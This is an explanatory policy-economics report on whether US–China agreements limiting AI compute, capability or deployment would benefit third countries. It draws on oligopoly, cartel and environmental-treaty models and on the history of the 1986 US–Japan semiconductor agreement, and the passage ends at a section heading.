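# When agreements between two technology powers benefit third countries: the 1986 semiconductor agreement and US–China deals on AI

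## The question, the basic terms and what the United States and China have agreed on AI

In 1986 the United States and Japan signed an agreement that set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips. Over the following decade South Korean firms, whose government had no part in the deal, rose to the top of that industry. An agreement between the United States and China on artificial intelligence (AI) might have a similar effect, with the two leaders holding back and a third country taking up what they left.

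South Korea's rise in memory chips came after the 1986 agreement, but that does not prove the agreement caused it, and an AI model is a very different product from a memory chip. Instead of helping other countries, the United States and China could use their lead in AI to write rules that suit themselves and keep everyone else behind. To help judge between these possibilities, this section defines a few terms that people often use loosely and sets out what the two governments have agreed so far, which is very little.

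### What a managed agreement is and what an outsider can gain

A managed agreement is a deal in which governments fix prices, quantities, market shares or capability limits for a technology instead of leaving them to competition. In most trade agreements, governments cut tariffs or other barriers, and firms then sell what they can at whatever price buyers will pay. The 1986 agreement managed prices. Every quarter the US Commerce Department set a "fair market value" for each Japanese company, which was its price floor, the lowest price at which it could sell. Japan also agreed to watch, and in effect to raise, the prices of its chips outside the United States and Japan, a practice known as third-market monitoring.

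A third country is one that is not a party to a two-power agreement but is affected by it. In economic models, a country or firm in this position is called the outsider.

An outsider can gain market share, profit or technical capability, but does not always gain all three together. Suppose a price floor forces a Japanese firm to charge $5 for a chip that it would have sold for $4. A Korean competitor can now charge $4.90 and gain market share by winning the Japanese firm's customers. If its factory is already full, it can instead sell the same number of chips and earn an extra 90 cents on each. Neither gain by itself enables the Korean firm to build the next generation of chips. A country has technical capability when its own people and firms can design and make the product at the leading edge, and can do so again when the leading edge moves.

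The distinction matters more in AI than it did in memory. A data-centre operator in the Gulf could buy American-designed chips, rent them to foreign AI companies and earn a great deal. Its country might then hold a large share of the world's AI computing even if everyone who knows how to train a leading model lived elsewhere. Only a gain in capability would put a third country at the AI frontier. Share and profit can help a country gain capability, because profit pays for research and large-scale production gives practice, but they do not guarantee it. Much of the argument over the Korean case is about this step from share and profit to capability.

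A third country can also catch up without speeding up. If the two leaders agree to stop advancing, a follower that keeps its old pace closes the gap, even if no customers, chips or engineers cross a border.

### Memory chips, frontier AI and compute

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main product in the 1986 dispute, is the standard working memory of a computer. It holds the programs and data the processor is using and loses them when the power goes off. It is called "dynamic" because it stores each bit as a small electric charge that drains away and must be restored many times a second. One maker's DRAM chip can usually replace another's of the same type and size, so buyers choose largely on price. A minimum price for one country's chips can therefore shift buyers to another country's factories fairly quickly, provided those factories have spare capacity.

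Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that led the field in 2024 is now far behind. Governments have no settled test for which models qualify. Before the first US–China talks of 2026, Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the two sides to start with basic terms "like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. An agreement that limits frontier models has to define them by something both sides can measure.

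The usual candidate is compute, which means both the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models and the amount of calculation this equipment performs. Engineers measure that amount in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40 per cent of that speed. The training run then takes 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A training cap would limit how many FLOP any developer may use to train one model. The European Union already uses a FLOP count in law, but to trigger extra duties and not as a ceiling. Its AI Act of 2024 presumed that a general-purpose model posed systemic risk once its training passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

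Governments can count and restrict compute more easily than the other things that go into a model. People can copy algorithms and data in seconds and carry them across a border, but chips are physical objects that factories make in known numbers and customs officers can stop. Large data centres are hard to hide because they draw so much electricity. The supply chain also has chokepoints, which are stages that so few firms or countries control that they can deny others access. ASML, a Dutch company, has long been the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest features on chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced processors. However, researchers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of compute, so a cap that is tight one year may allow much more capable models a few years later.

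### Three kinds of AI deal

What a third country might gain depends on what the two powers agree to limit, and possible US–China deals fall into three kinds.

A compute deal limits chips, data centres or the amount of calculation. It might cap the number of advanced chips in each country or the amount of calculation used for training. Its weak point is that chips and training runs could go to a country that has not accepted a limit.

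In a safety deal, the governments limit capability itself. They might forbid models that pass some measured level of ability, or forbid them until the developer has shown adequate safeguards. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that the two governments should discuss how fast the most capable models should advance. Some AI companies have since proposed capability limits of their own. A safety deal could leave developers in third countries free to pass the point where American and Chinese developers had to stop.

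A deployment deal lets developers build a model but limits its release or use. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri on what the two countries should discuss next, proposes that the talks turn to what developers must do before they release a system. A stricter deal would bar the release of open-weight models above some threshold. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with enough compute can run or adapt it. Release limits count as managed agreements because they keep a capability off the market, much as a quota keeps goods off it.

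A deal can combine features of more than one kind. For example, a rule that every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must pass a test before release uses compute to decide which models are covered, but it restricts their release. It counts as a deployment deal because a rule's effect on outsiders depends mostly on what the rule forbids.

Two more terms describe what can happen once a deal is in force. Leakage is the share of a restricted activity that moves outside the agreement instead of stopping. If an agreement removes 100 large training runs from the United States and China, and 30 of them take place in other countries instead, leakage is 30 per cent. Backfilling happens when a new supplier replaces one that the rules have barred from selling to a customer. The two can occur separately. For example, a Korean firm that sells chips to a customer whom American firms may no longer serve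 is backfilling, even if no training run has moved.

Some governments worry much more about exclusion than about leakage. In September 2026 Pakistan warned the UN Security Council that safety rules must not turn into "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, interpreted this as criticism of American controls on advanced chips, or of a set of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate.

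### What the two governments have put in writing

Washington and Beijing first held government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The Geopolitechs newsletter's *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the talks as another way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Later that year, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published ahead of the 2026 talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between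 the two countries up to then. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

Donald Trump and Xi started again in 2026, when they planned four meetings. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) lists them as Beijing in May, Washington in September, Shenzhen in November and the G20 leaders' meeting in Miami in mid-December. In Beijing the two presidents agreed to open talks on AI. The first session took place in September, and China's commerce ministry placed it "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", in the words of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the American side. So the officials who discuss AI risk are largely those who bargain over tariffs, which makes it easier to trade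 a safety promise for access to chips. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week, though neither government has publicly proposed such a trade.

On 26 September, after Xi's state visit, each government published its own text of what had been agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, in which AI is seventh. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the American and Chinese sentences on AI side by side, and they are nearly identical. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

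The American and Chinese texts differ in small ways. The American text says the next exchange will happen "by" November 2026, while the Chinese text says "in" November. The White House uses "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI, and announced that both sides had agreed to use it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. If the two governments cannot agree on a name for the subject of their talks, they are probably some way from a shared definition of a frontier model.

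Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The gap remained on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account that belongs to China's state broadcaster, discussed possible subjects for the November session in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said the two sides should first settle what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents a country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a country that fails to report. The last item would be the first real obligation in the arrangement. The account also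 wanted more countries to have a voice.

The September summit brought no announced change on chips. Björn Jerdén, director of the Swedish National China Centre, noted in *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* (Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2026) that the two sides announced no easing of export controls. The Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), judged that the summit had produced "no major breakthroughs", although analysts in the report thought the working-level contacts were worth having.

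The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November added even less to the written record. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's own view, whereas it uses "the two sides agreed" for a plan of action on the general relationship. It does not mention military AI.

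### What officials have said

American officials have described more than this. On 10 November, before the trip, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the United States expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment "firmly in command" (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Treasury published the speech, but it sets out only one government's expectations. Exchanging testing methods would also leave each country free to release any model it liked.

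Trump's remarks on AI have varied. In September, on the morning of the Washington summit, he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China took the same position. In Shenzhen the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but this is a news aggregator's summary and so a weak source for a diplomatic commitment. Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

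The most specific claim came a day later, when Bessent, back from China, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he said, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first commitment would cover a single drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contains either version. There is therefore no text that could settle which one Xi accepted, if he accepted either.

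Read literally, the military understanding would limit how AI is used, which makes it a small deployment deal. It would create almost no opportunities for a third country, because neither the United States nor China would leave a market or slow the development of a model.

It is also unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Bessent did not mention one in his remarks on 20 November, as Reuters reported them, and on 24 November Caixin still described the next session as due that month. Brookings lists issues that the dialogue has not yet properly addressed: who takes part, how to treat open-source models, whether China may use American AI models, how the talks relate to chip export controls, and how to bring in other countries. All but the first directly affect what a third country could gain or lose.

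As of early December 2026, the two countries have a forum, a plan for an alert channel and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. None of these limits compute or capability, or amounts to a managed agreement. The existing limits on compute are American export controls, which Washington imposes alone. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, it extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent told CNBC that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American designer Nvidia, remained the most advanced that China could buy under licence. The dispute over chips and export controls was still open when the leaders parted, Ng (2026) reported from the summit in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

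## Why restraint by two leaders can reward an outsider

The United States and China have not yet agreed to any restraint, so the likely effect on a third country has to be inferred from theory and older cases. The Cournot model is a good starting point. In this model, a few firms sell the same good, each chooses how much to make given what the others make, and the price depends on the total. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) uses the model for DRAM, since different makers' chips sell at essentially the same price.

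### Three producers and one agreement

Suppose there are two leaders and one outsider. The price in dollars is 120 minus total output, and every unit costs $20 to make. A producer that makes q units while its rivals make R between them earns q × (100 − q − R), which is largest when q is half of (100 − R). If all three follow that rule, each makes 25 units. Total output is 75, the price is $45, and each producer earns $25 per unit, or $625.

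Now the leaders agree to act as one producer. Before the agreement, each leader ignored the loss that its extra output caused the other by lowering the price. Together they count that loss, so they produce less. If the outsider stayed at 25 units, the leaders would cut their combined output from 50 units to 37.5, which would raise the price to $57.50 and their joint profit from $1,250 to $1,406.

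But at that price the outsider wants to sell more. It maximizes its profit by making 31.25 units, which lowers the price to $51.25 and the leaders' joint profit to $1,172, less than they earned before the agreement. The leaders cut output again and the outsider expands again, in smaller and smaller steps, until the leaders together make 33.3 units, the outsider makes the same number, and the price is $53.33. The outsider then earns $1,111, while the leaders split the same amount and get $556 each.

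The leaders withdrew 16.7 units from the market and the outsider added 8.3, so leakage is 50 per cent. In this model, one outsider with room to grow always replaces half of what the leaders withdraw. Two outsiders would replace two thirds, and four would replace four fifths.

### How much room the outsider has

If the outsider's factory in this example could make no more than 27 units, the outsider could barely respond to the leaders' restraint. The leaders' best joint output would be half of (100 − 27), or 36.5 units, and the price would be $56.50. Each leader would earn about $666, more than the $625 it earned before, and the outsider would earn about $986.

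By the same rule, if the outsider can make at most k units, each leader earns (100 − k)² ÷ 8. That is more than the $625 each would earn without the agreement only when k is below about 29.3. If the outsider can raise its output by a little over 17 per cent, the agreement therefore leaves the countries that signed it worse off.

| Situation | Outsider's output | Price | Outsider's profit | Each leader's profit |
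|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 25 | $45.00 | $625 | $625 |
| Agreement, outsider cannot expand | 25 | $57.50 | $938 | $703 |
| Agreement, outsider can make 27 | 27 | $56.50 | $986 | $666 |
| Agreement, outsider can make 29.3 | 29.3 | $55.36 | $1,036 | $625 |
| Agreement, no limit on outsider | 33.3 | $53.33 | $1,111 | $556 |

The outsider gains from every version of the agreement because the price goes up, even if it cannot produce more. How much it can expand determines whether the leaders gain too, and whether the outsider also gains market share or only earns more profit on the same sales.

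An agreement can also benefit the leaders if the outsider is small. For example, if the outsider can never make more than 10 units, each leader earns $900 and the outsider $300 without an agreement; with one, each leader earns $1,012 and the outsider $450. The memory market of 1986 was closer to this case. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concluded that the price floor guaranteed above-normal profits to memory producers, about 90 per cent of which were Japanese firms.

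Capacity also changes with time. Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost of a new chip plant at around $20 billion, so an outsider without spare capacity cannot respond at once. Suppose the outsider in our example needs three years to build a plant that frees it from the limit of 27 units. During those years each leader gains $41 a year from the agreement, while the outsider earns an extra $361 a year, which it can put towards the plant. Once the plant opens, each leader loses $69 a year, and in less than two years these losses exceed its earlier gains. Governments that looked only at the first three years would think their agreement was working.

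An outsider can raise output sooner if it has idle factories. Across the semiconductor industry, plants ran at between 43 and 78 per cent of capacity from 1978 to 1992, according to industry figures that Irwin and Klenow cite. The economist Kenneth Flamm was confident that capacity limits held DRAM makers back only for about a year, from mid-1988 to mid-1989. In AI, the corresponding limits would be chips, electricity and people who know how to train leading models, and third countries differ greatly in how much of each they have.

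### What the work on mergers and cartels adds

The leaders' loss in the example illustrates an old result about mergers. *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) showed that in a Cournot market some mergers reduce the joint profits of the firms that combine. Eric Dunaway's university lecture, *Horizontal Merger Paradox* (2017), derives the three-firm case in general form and adds a rule of thumb: with identical firms and no cost savings, at least 80 per cent of the firms have to merge before the merger pays. In an industry of ten, it takes nine. In an industry of three, it takes all of them, so the two leaders cannot profit while the outsider is free to respond.

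Dunaway also considers ways a merger could still be profitable for the merging firms, such as by cutting duplicated costs. In our example the leaders' joint loss is $139, so an agreement that let them cut more than $139 of overlapping spending would leave them better off even with an unconstrained outsider. Two countries each spending heavily to keep up with the other could well be in that position.

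The merged firm might also be able to commit to its output before the others choose theirs. If it can, nothing changes with three producers, because the pair still makes 50 units. With four producers, and so two outsiders, the pair's profit rises from $800 to $833 and each outsider's falls from $400 to $278. The pair earns more by raising its output, so this is no longer restraint. Buyers gain because the price falls from $40 to $36.67.

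In 1986 the two governments managed prices rather than quantities, which is closer to an earlier model of cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models a cartel that sets the price while outside firms take it as given. Each outside firm produces until one more unit would cost it as much as the price. The paper proves that outsiders always earn more than cartel members with the same costs. Members still earn more than they would under full competition, and their profits rise as the cartel grows.

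Members do better here than in the Cournot example partly because the comparison is with a fully competitive market, in which they had no power over the price. They also do better because each extra unit costs an outsider more than the last, which eventually stops it from expanding, as the limit of 27 units does.

D'Aspremont and colleagues argue that a member may stay in a cartel even if outsiders do better, because leaving would bring the price down. They call a cartel internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, allowing for that fall in price, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining, allowing for the rise in price that would follow.

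In the three-producer example, when the outsider is unconstrained, a leader earns $556 in the agreement and $625 if it quits, so the agreement falls apart. When the outsider is limited to 27 units, a leader earns $666 in the agreement and $625 if it quits, so it stays. The outsider will not join in either case, because all three acting as one would share $2,500, or $833 each, and it already earns $1,111 without the limit and $986 with it.

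D'Aspremont and colleagues showed that when the number of firms is finite, there is always a cartel of some size that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In their example, that cartel has three members whenever the industry has at least four firms. With ten firms, it raises the price by only 2.3 per cent, and its members earn 2.3 per cent more than under competition, while the seven outsiders earn 4.7 per cent more. A cartel of two would not last, because a third firm would want to join.

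The economist George Stigler wrote in 1950 that the promoter of a merger gets from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". A third country might well welcome a US–China agreement in the same way, without joining it.

### Treaties that no court enforces

Firms can sign contracts that courts will enforce, at least where cartels are legal. Governments mostly cannot, so the members of a treaty must prefer keeping it to breaking it. Economists call such a treaty self-enforcing and use the cartel tests to find out how many countries will stay in. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) finds that the answer is usually discouraging when many countries share the resource.

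A page from FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, gives an example from Barrett's earlier research. Ten identical countries can each pay to cut pollution, and every country benefits from the total cut. With no treaty, each has a net benefit of 3,800. If two sign a treaty and choose their cuts jointly, each of them gets 4,000, but the other eight get 4,600 without doing anything extra, which is called free riding. A third country that signs also gets 4,600, so it loses nothing by joining. A fourth would get 5,600 inside the treaty and 6,200 outside, so it stays out. The treaty therefore stops at three members, and the ten countries get a combined 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation.

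The outsiders in this example enjoy cleaner air without changing what they do. A US–China limit on dangerous AI models could likewise make a third country safer, whether or not it had an AI industry. If it did have one, its developers might also win customers or catch up. Either gain gives the country a reason not to sign.

Later models have mostly confirmed that such treaties stay small. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*. They report that only two or three countries typically join without extra incentives, and never more than four in one common version of the model. Models that add payments between members, punishments or links to other issues have produced larger treaties. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) argued that there is no fixed limit on the number of countries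 that can cooperate, since three are already too many for some problems while 200 is a small number for others.

Having only two members may weaken an AI agreement less than a climate agreement. Most of these models treat countries as identical, so two out of ten control a fifth of the problem. The United States and China have far more than an equal share of frontier AI, and an agreement between them could cover most of it at the start. It is less clear that this coverage would last. In the model of *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), the gap in emissions between members and non-members widens as the planet warms, and the stable coalition shrinks. An AI agreement would face a similar problem if third countries kept advancing their AI while its members did not.

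### Learning by doing

In the argument so far, the outsider's gain lasts only as long as the agreement. It can last longer if producers get better with practice, which economists call learning by doing. In chip-making the improvement is mostly in the yield, the share of chips that work. Early in a product's life a plant may throw away as much as 90 per cent of its output, but with experience the waste can fall below 10 per cent.

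Irwin and Klenow estimated how fast production costs fell for seven generations of DRAM, using quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares by assuming Cournot competition. On average, unit cost fell by about 20 per cent each time a firm's total output to date doubled. The estimates for individual generations are less robust than this average. When they allowed for a steady trend over time, the average was still 18 per cent, but the rate for the 1-megabit chip dropped to about 1 per cent.

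The example of the three producers shows the effect of a 20 per cent rate. Each has made 100 units so far and has a unit cost of $20. For six years the leaders restrain themselves and make 16.7 units a year each, while the outsider makes 33.3. (Everyone would make somewhat more as costs fell, but the example ignores this.) At the end, each leader has made 200 units in total, one doubling, so its unit cost has fallen by 20 per cent to $16. The outsider has made 300 units, and its unit cost is about $14.04, or 12 per cent lower than the leaders'.

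Then the agreement ends and all three compete as before, but the outsider keeps a modest advantage. It makes 27.5 units and earns about $755, while each leader makes 25.5 units and earns about $651. Its market share is 35 per cent, up from a third. After six more years at those outputs, its cost would still be about 8.5 per cent lower than theirs.

The outsider's advantage is smaller because firms also learn from each other's production. Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learns about three times as much from a unit of its own output as from a unit made by another firm. If a rival's unit counts for a third as much as a firm's own, the outsider's cost lead in the example shrinks from 12 per cent to about 5.

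Irwin and Klenow also found that learning crossed borders as easily as it spread between firms in the same country, so a foreign newcomer gains experience from the leaders' production. Suppose two leaders have each made 900 units and the newcomer has made none. If a unit made by another firm adds a third as much experience as a unit of one's own, the newcomer starts with the equivalent of 600 units and each leader has 1,200. The newcomer is one doubling behind, so its unit cost is 25 per cent higher than theirs. An agreement that raised the leaders' effective costs by 25 per cent would offset that disadvantage. Irwin and Klenow estimated that the 1986 agreement raised Japanese producers' effective costs by about that much for two generations of DRAM, the 64K and the 256K, at a time when Korean makers were entering the market. The effect on the 1-megabit chip, which was just going into production,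 was much smaller.

A price floor can hurt the leaders further when there is a learning curve, meaning that a firm's costs fall as it produces more. Such a firm has good reason to sell below its current cost at first, because each sale brings it closer to those lower costs. A floor based on current cost forbids this, but outsiders not bound by it can still do so. Baldwin's main criticism of the 1986 floor was that it ignored the learning curve.

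How long an advantage lasts also depends on whether experience with one product helps with the next. Irwin and Klenow found that experience carried over substantially in only two of seven DRAM generations. Between the 16K and 64K chips, seven firms with no production experience entered the market and five firms left. They concluded that, with product cycles of three to five years, gains from promoting the industry may not last long. This suggests that, to keep its advantage, an outsider would have to invest its extra profit in new plants and research before the next generation arrived.

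More recent work gives more support to the idea of a lasting lead. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used data from 2004 to 2019 and estimated a learning rate of around 22 per cent. They found that experience with one technology helped the same manufacturer with others. They also found strong learning across borders, but doubt that it happens automatically. It probably comes through investment, licensing, joint research and shared customers, and firms can refuse any of these.

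### Where these models mislead

Cournot's model assumes that all producers sell identical products, but AI models differ. Suppose that an extra unit from a rival lowers a firm's price by 50 cents instead of a full dollar, because some customers do not see the products as substitutes. With the other numbers unchanged, each producer earns $1,111 before the agreement. Afterwards the outsider earns $1,322 and each leader $1,116. The outsider gains 19 per cent, compared with 78 per cent when the products are identical. Leakage halves to 25 per cent, and the leaders are very slightly better off than before the agreement.

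Restraint can help the leaders more when firms compete on price. When two firms raise their prices, a rival that also sets a price will often raise its own instead of flooding the market. In the model of *The Price and Variety Effects of Horizontal Mergers* (2024), mergers always increase the profits of every firm in the industry, including those that merged. Posada found that when products differ, outsiders do not necessarily free ride on a cartel. A third country whose models are clearly weaker than the American and Chinese ones should therefore expect to gain less from a deal than a maker of standard memory chips would.

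The example also assumes that the outsider can buy whatever it needs. Suppose it depends on the leaders for machines or software and they charge more for them. If this raises the outsider's unit cost from $20 to $32.50, it loses its entire gain from the agreement. Its profit returns to $625, while each leader earns $703.

*How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (Bown 2020) describes how Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, bought chips from Taiwan and South Korea after Washington restricted American sales to it. The United States responded to this backfilling by threatening to cut off the American equipment and software that the Taiwanese and Korean suppliers relied on. Goldberg and colleagues found that no country other than the United States had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. The leaders' control over inputs may matter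 more to a third country than anything in the text of an agreement.

In these models, profits come from sales, but governments may care much more about who builds the most capable AI first. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of verifiable limits built into AI chips, a two-sided agreement is more stable the less a country could raise its chance of winning the race by breaking the agreement, and the more it reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would harm both sides.

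That model has only two sides, but an outsider can be added. Suppose that winning is worth 100, that each leader has a 45 per cent chance and the outsider 10, and that an all-out race carries a 20 per cent risk of a catastrophe that leaves everybody with nothing. Each leader can then expect 0.8 × 45, or 36, and the outsider 8. If the leaders agree to slow down, their chances fall to 40 per cent each and the outsider's rises to 20. If the deal also cuts the risk of catastrophe to 10 per cent, each leader still expects 36 and the outsider 18, and any greater reduction in risk would leave the leaders better off than before. If it cuts the risk only to 15 per cent, each leader expects 34 and would rather have kept racing, while the outsider, without selling anything, expects 17, more than twice what it had before.

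## How the 1986 semiconductor agreement worked and was enforced

In 1986, Japan's government promised the United States that it would stop Japanese chipmakers from selling cheaply, and then had to find a way to make them comply. The chipmakers had not planned to hold back for their own gain, as leaders do in the models.

### The slump of 1985 and the trade cases

American sales of microcomputers grew fivefold between 1981 and 1984, and chipmakers built factories to match, but in 1985 sales fell 8 per cent. The price of a 64K DRAM, which stores about 64,000 bits, went from roughly $3 in early 1984 to 75 cents by the middle of 1985, and the newer 256K chip went from $31 to $3. One American maker, Mostek, went bankrupt, while Intel, Motorola, National Semiconductor and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) stopped making DRAMs. The only American companies still making them for sale were Texas Instruments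 and Micron, a small company in Idaho, though IBM and AT&T made some for their own use.

The American industry blamed its 1985 losses on Japanese firms, which by 1986 held about 75 per cent of the DRAM market. In *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, the economist Douglas Irwin (1996) attributes most of the losses to the slump in demand. He points out that Japanese chipmakers also lost money and laid off workers, and that their share of the American market fell after 1984. By one official estimate, weaker demand accounted for three quarters of the revenue that American chip companies lost in 1985.

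One of the two kinds of remedy American law offered the industry was Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government retaliate against foreign trade practices it judges unfair. In June 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association filed a petition under Section 301, arguing that Japan kept foreign chips out of its market. American firms had 83 per cent of chip sales at home and 55 per cent in Europe, but only 11 per cent in Japan.

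Antidumping law lets the government put a duty on imports sold below "fair value", which can be the price in the exporter's home market or the cost of production plus a profit. Micron filed a dumping case on 64K DRAMs ten days after the association's petition. In September Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor filed one on EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data when the power is off. In December the Commerce Department took the unusual step of opening its own case, on DRAMs of 256K and above. Clyde Prestowitz, the official who proposed it, later wrote that the negotiators needed "shock treatment" to gain leverage over Japan.

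These cases had fixed deadlines. In March 1986 the department announced preliminary dumping margins of 20 to 109 per cent on the larger DRAMs, and importers had to post bonds at once. In May the House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 to recommend retaliation if the market-access talks failed. The two governments settled shortly before midnight on 30 July, as the final rulings were coming due.

### Price floors in the American market

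Japan and the United States signed the semiconductor agreement on 2 September 1986, and it was to run until 31 July 1991. The United States filed the text with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, and GATT circulated it as *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States* (1986).

For EPROMs and for DRAMs of 256K and above, the main obligations fell on the Japanese companies. Each signed a "suspension agreement" with the Commerce Department. The department suspended its antidumping case, and in return the company reported its American sales and its costs and kept its prices at or above its quarterly floor. The floors had legal force because the department could revive the case and the antidumping duties if companies violated the agreements.

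The cost rules attached to the agreement set out how to calculate the lowest fair price for the chips that Japan's government monitored. A company took its average manufacturing cost for the quarter, including idle time and rejected chips, added general expenses of at least 10 per cent of that cost, and then added a profit of 8 per cent of the total. For a chip that cost $2.00 to make, general expenses were at least 20 cents and profit was about 18 cents, so the lowest fair price was about $2.38. The Commerce Department also allowed for an 8 per cent profit, according to Bartl (1992), in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*.

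Each company had its own price floor so that efficient producers could still undercut the others. The floors were based on past costs, but chip costs fall quickly. The department set the first floors in August 1986 using old production data, and by late September the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. This shocked computer makers, many of whom had thought the high dumping margins were a bargaining tactic. The chipmakers' association gave the department better data, and the next quarter's floors were lower.

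Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran a separate procedure for a longer list of chips, including microprocessors and other kinds of memory. Exporters sent MITI their costs and prices on a 35-entry form. If Washington suspected that a company was selling one of these chips below fair value in the United States, it could demand consultations of up to 14 days. Japan had promised to "take appropriate actions available under laws and regulations in Japan" to prevent such sales.

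### Why the agreement reached into other markets

Early in 1986 MITI had offered a simpler deal, with a price floor or export limit only on shipments to the United States. The American industry refused, and then the US government did too. Japanese firms would have sent the chips they could no longer sell in the United States to Europe and Asia, where prices would have fallen and American chipmakers would have lost sales. American computer makers would have paid more for memory than their foreign competitors, making the United States what Irwin calls a "high-price island".

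Cheap chips sold abroad would also have reached the United States. When chips cost less in Asia, traders bought them there, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them over the border. The boot of a car held about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 a chip was worth around $50,000 a trip.

The negotiators therefore added a clause on third countries, but gave it much less force. Japan promised only to "monitor, as appropriate, costs and export prices" of chips that Japanese firms exported from Japan. The agreement provided for action to prevent cheap sales in the American market, but not in other countries. MITI later denied that it had any duty to stop dumping elsewhere. Irwin thinks the clause's opening words, "in order to prevent dumping", imply at least some responsibility.

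American law allowed Washington to put duties on chips entering the United States, but gave it no authority over the price of a Japanese chip in Singapore, and no one had ever proved dumping in third-country markets. In practice, MITI monitored exports to 16 markets, which took 97 per cent of Japan's chip exports.

### The side letter on 20 per cent

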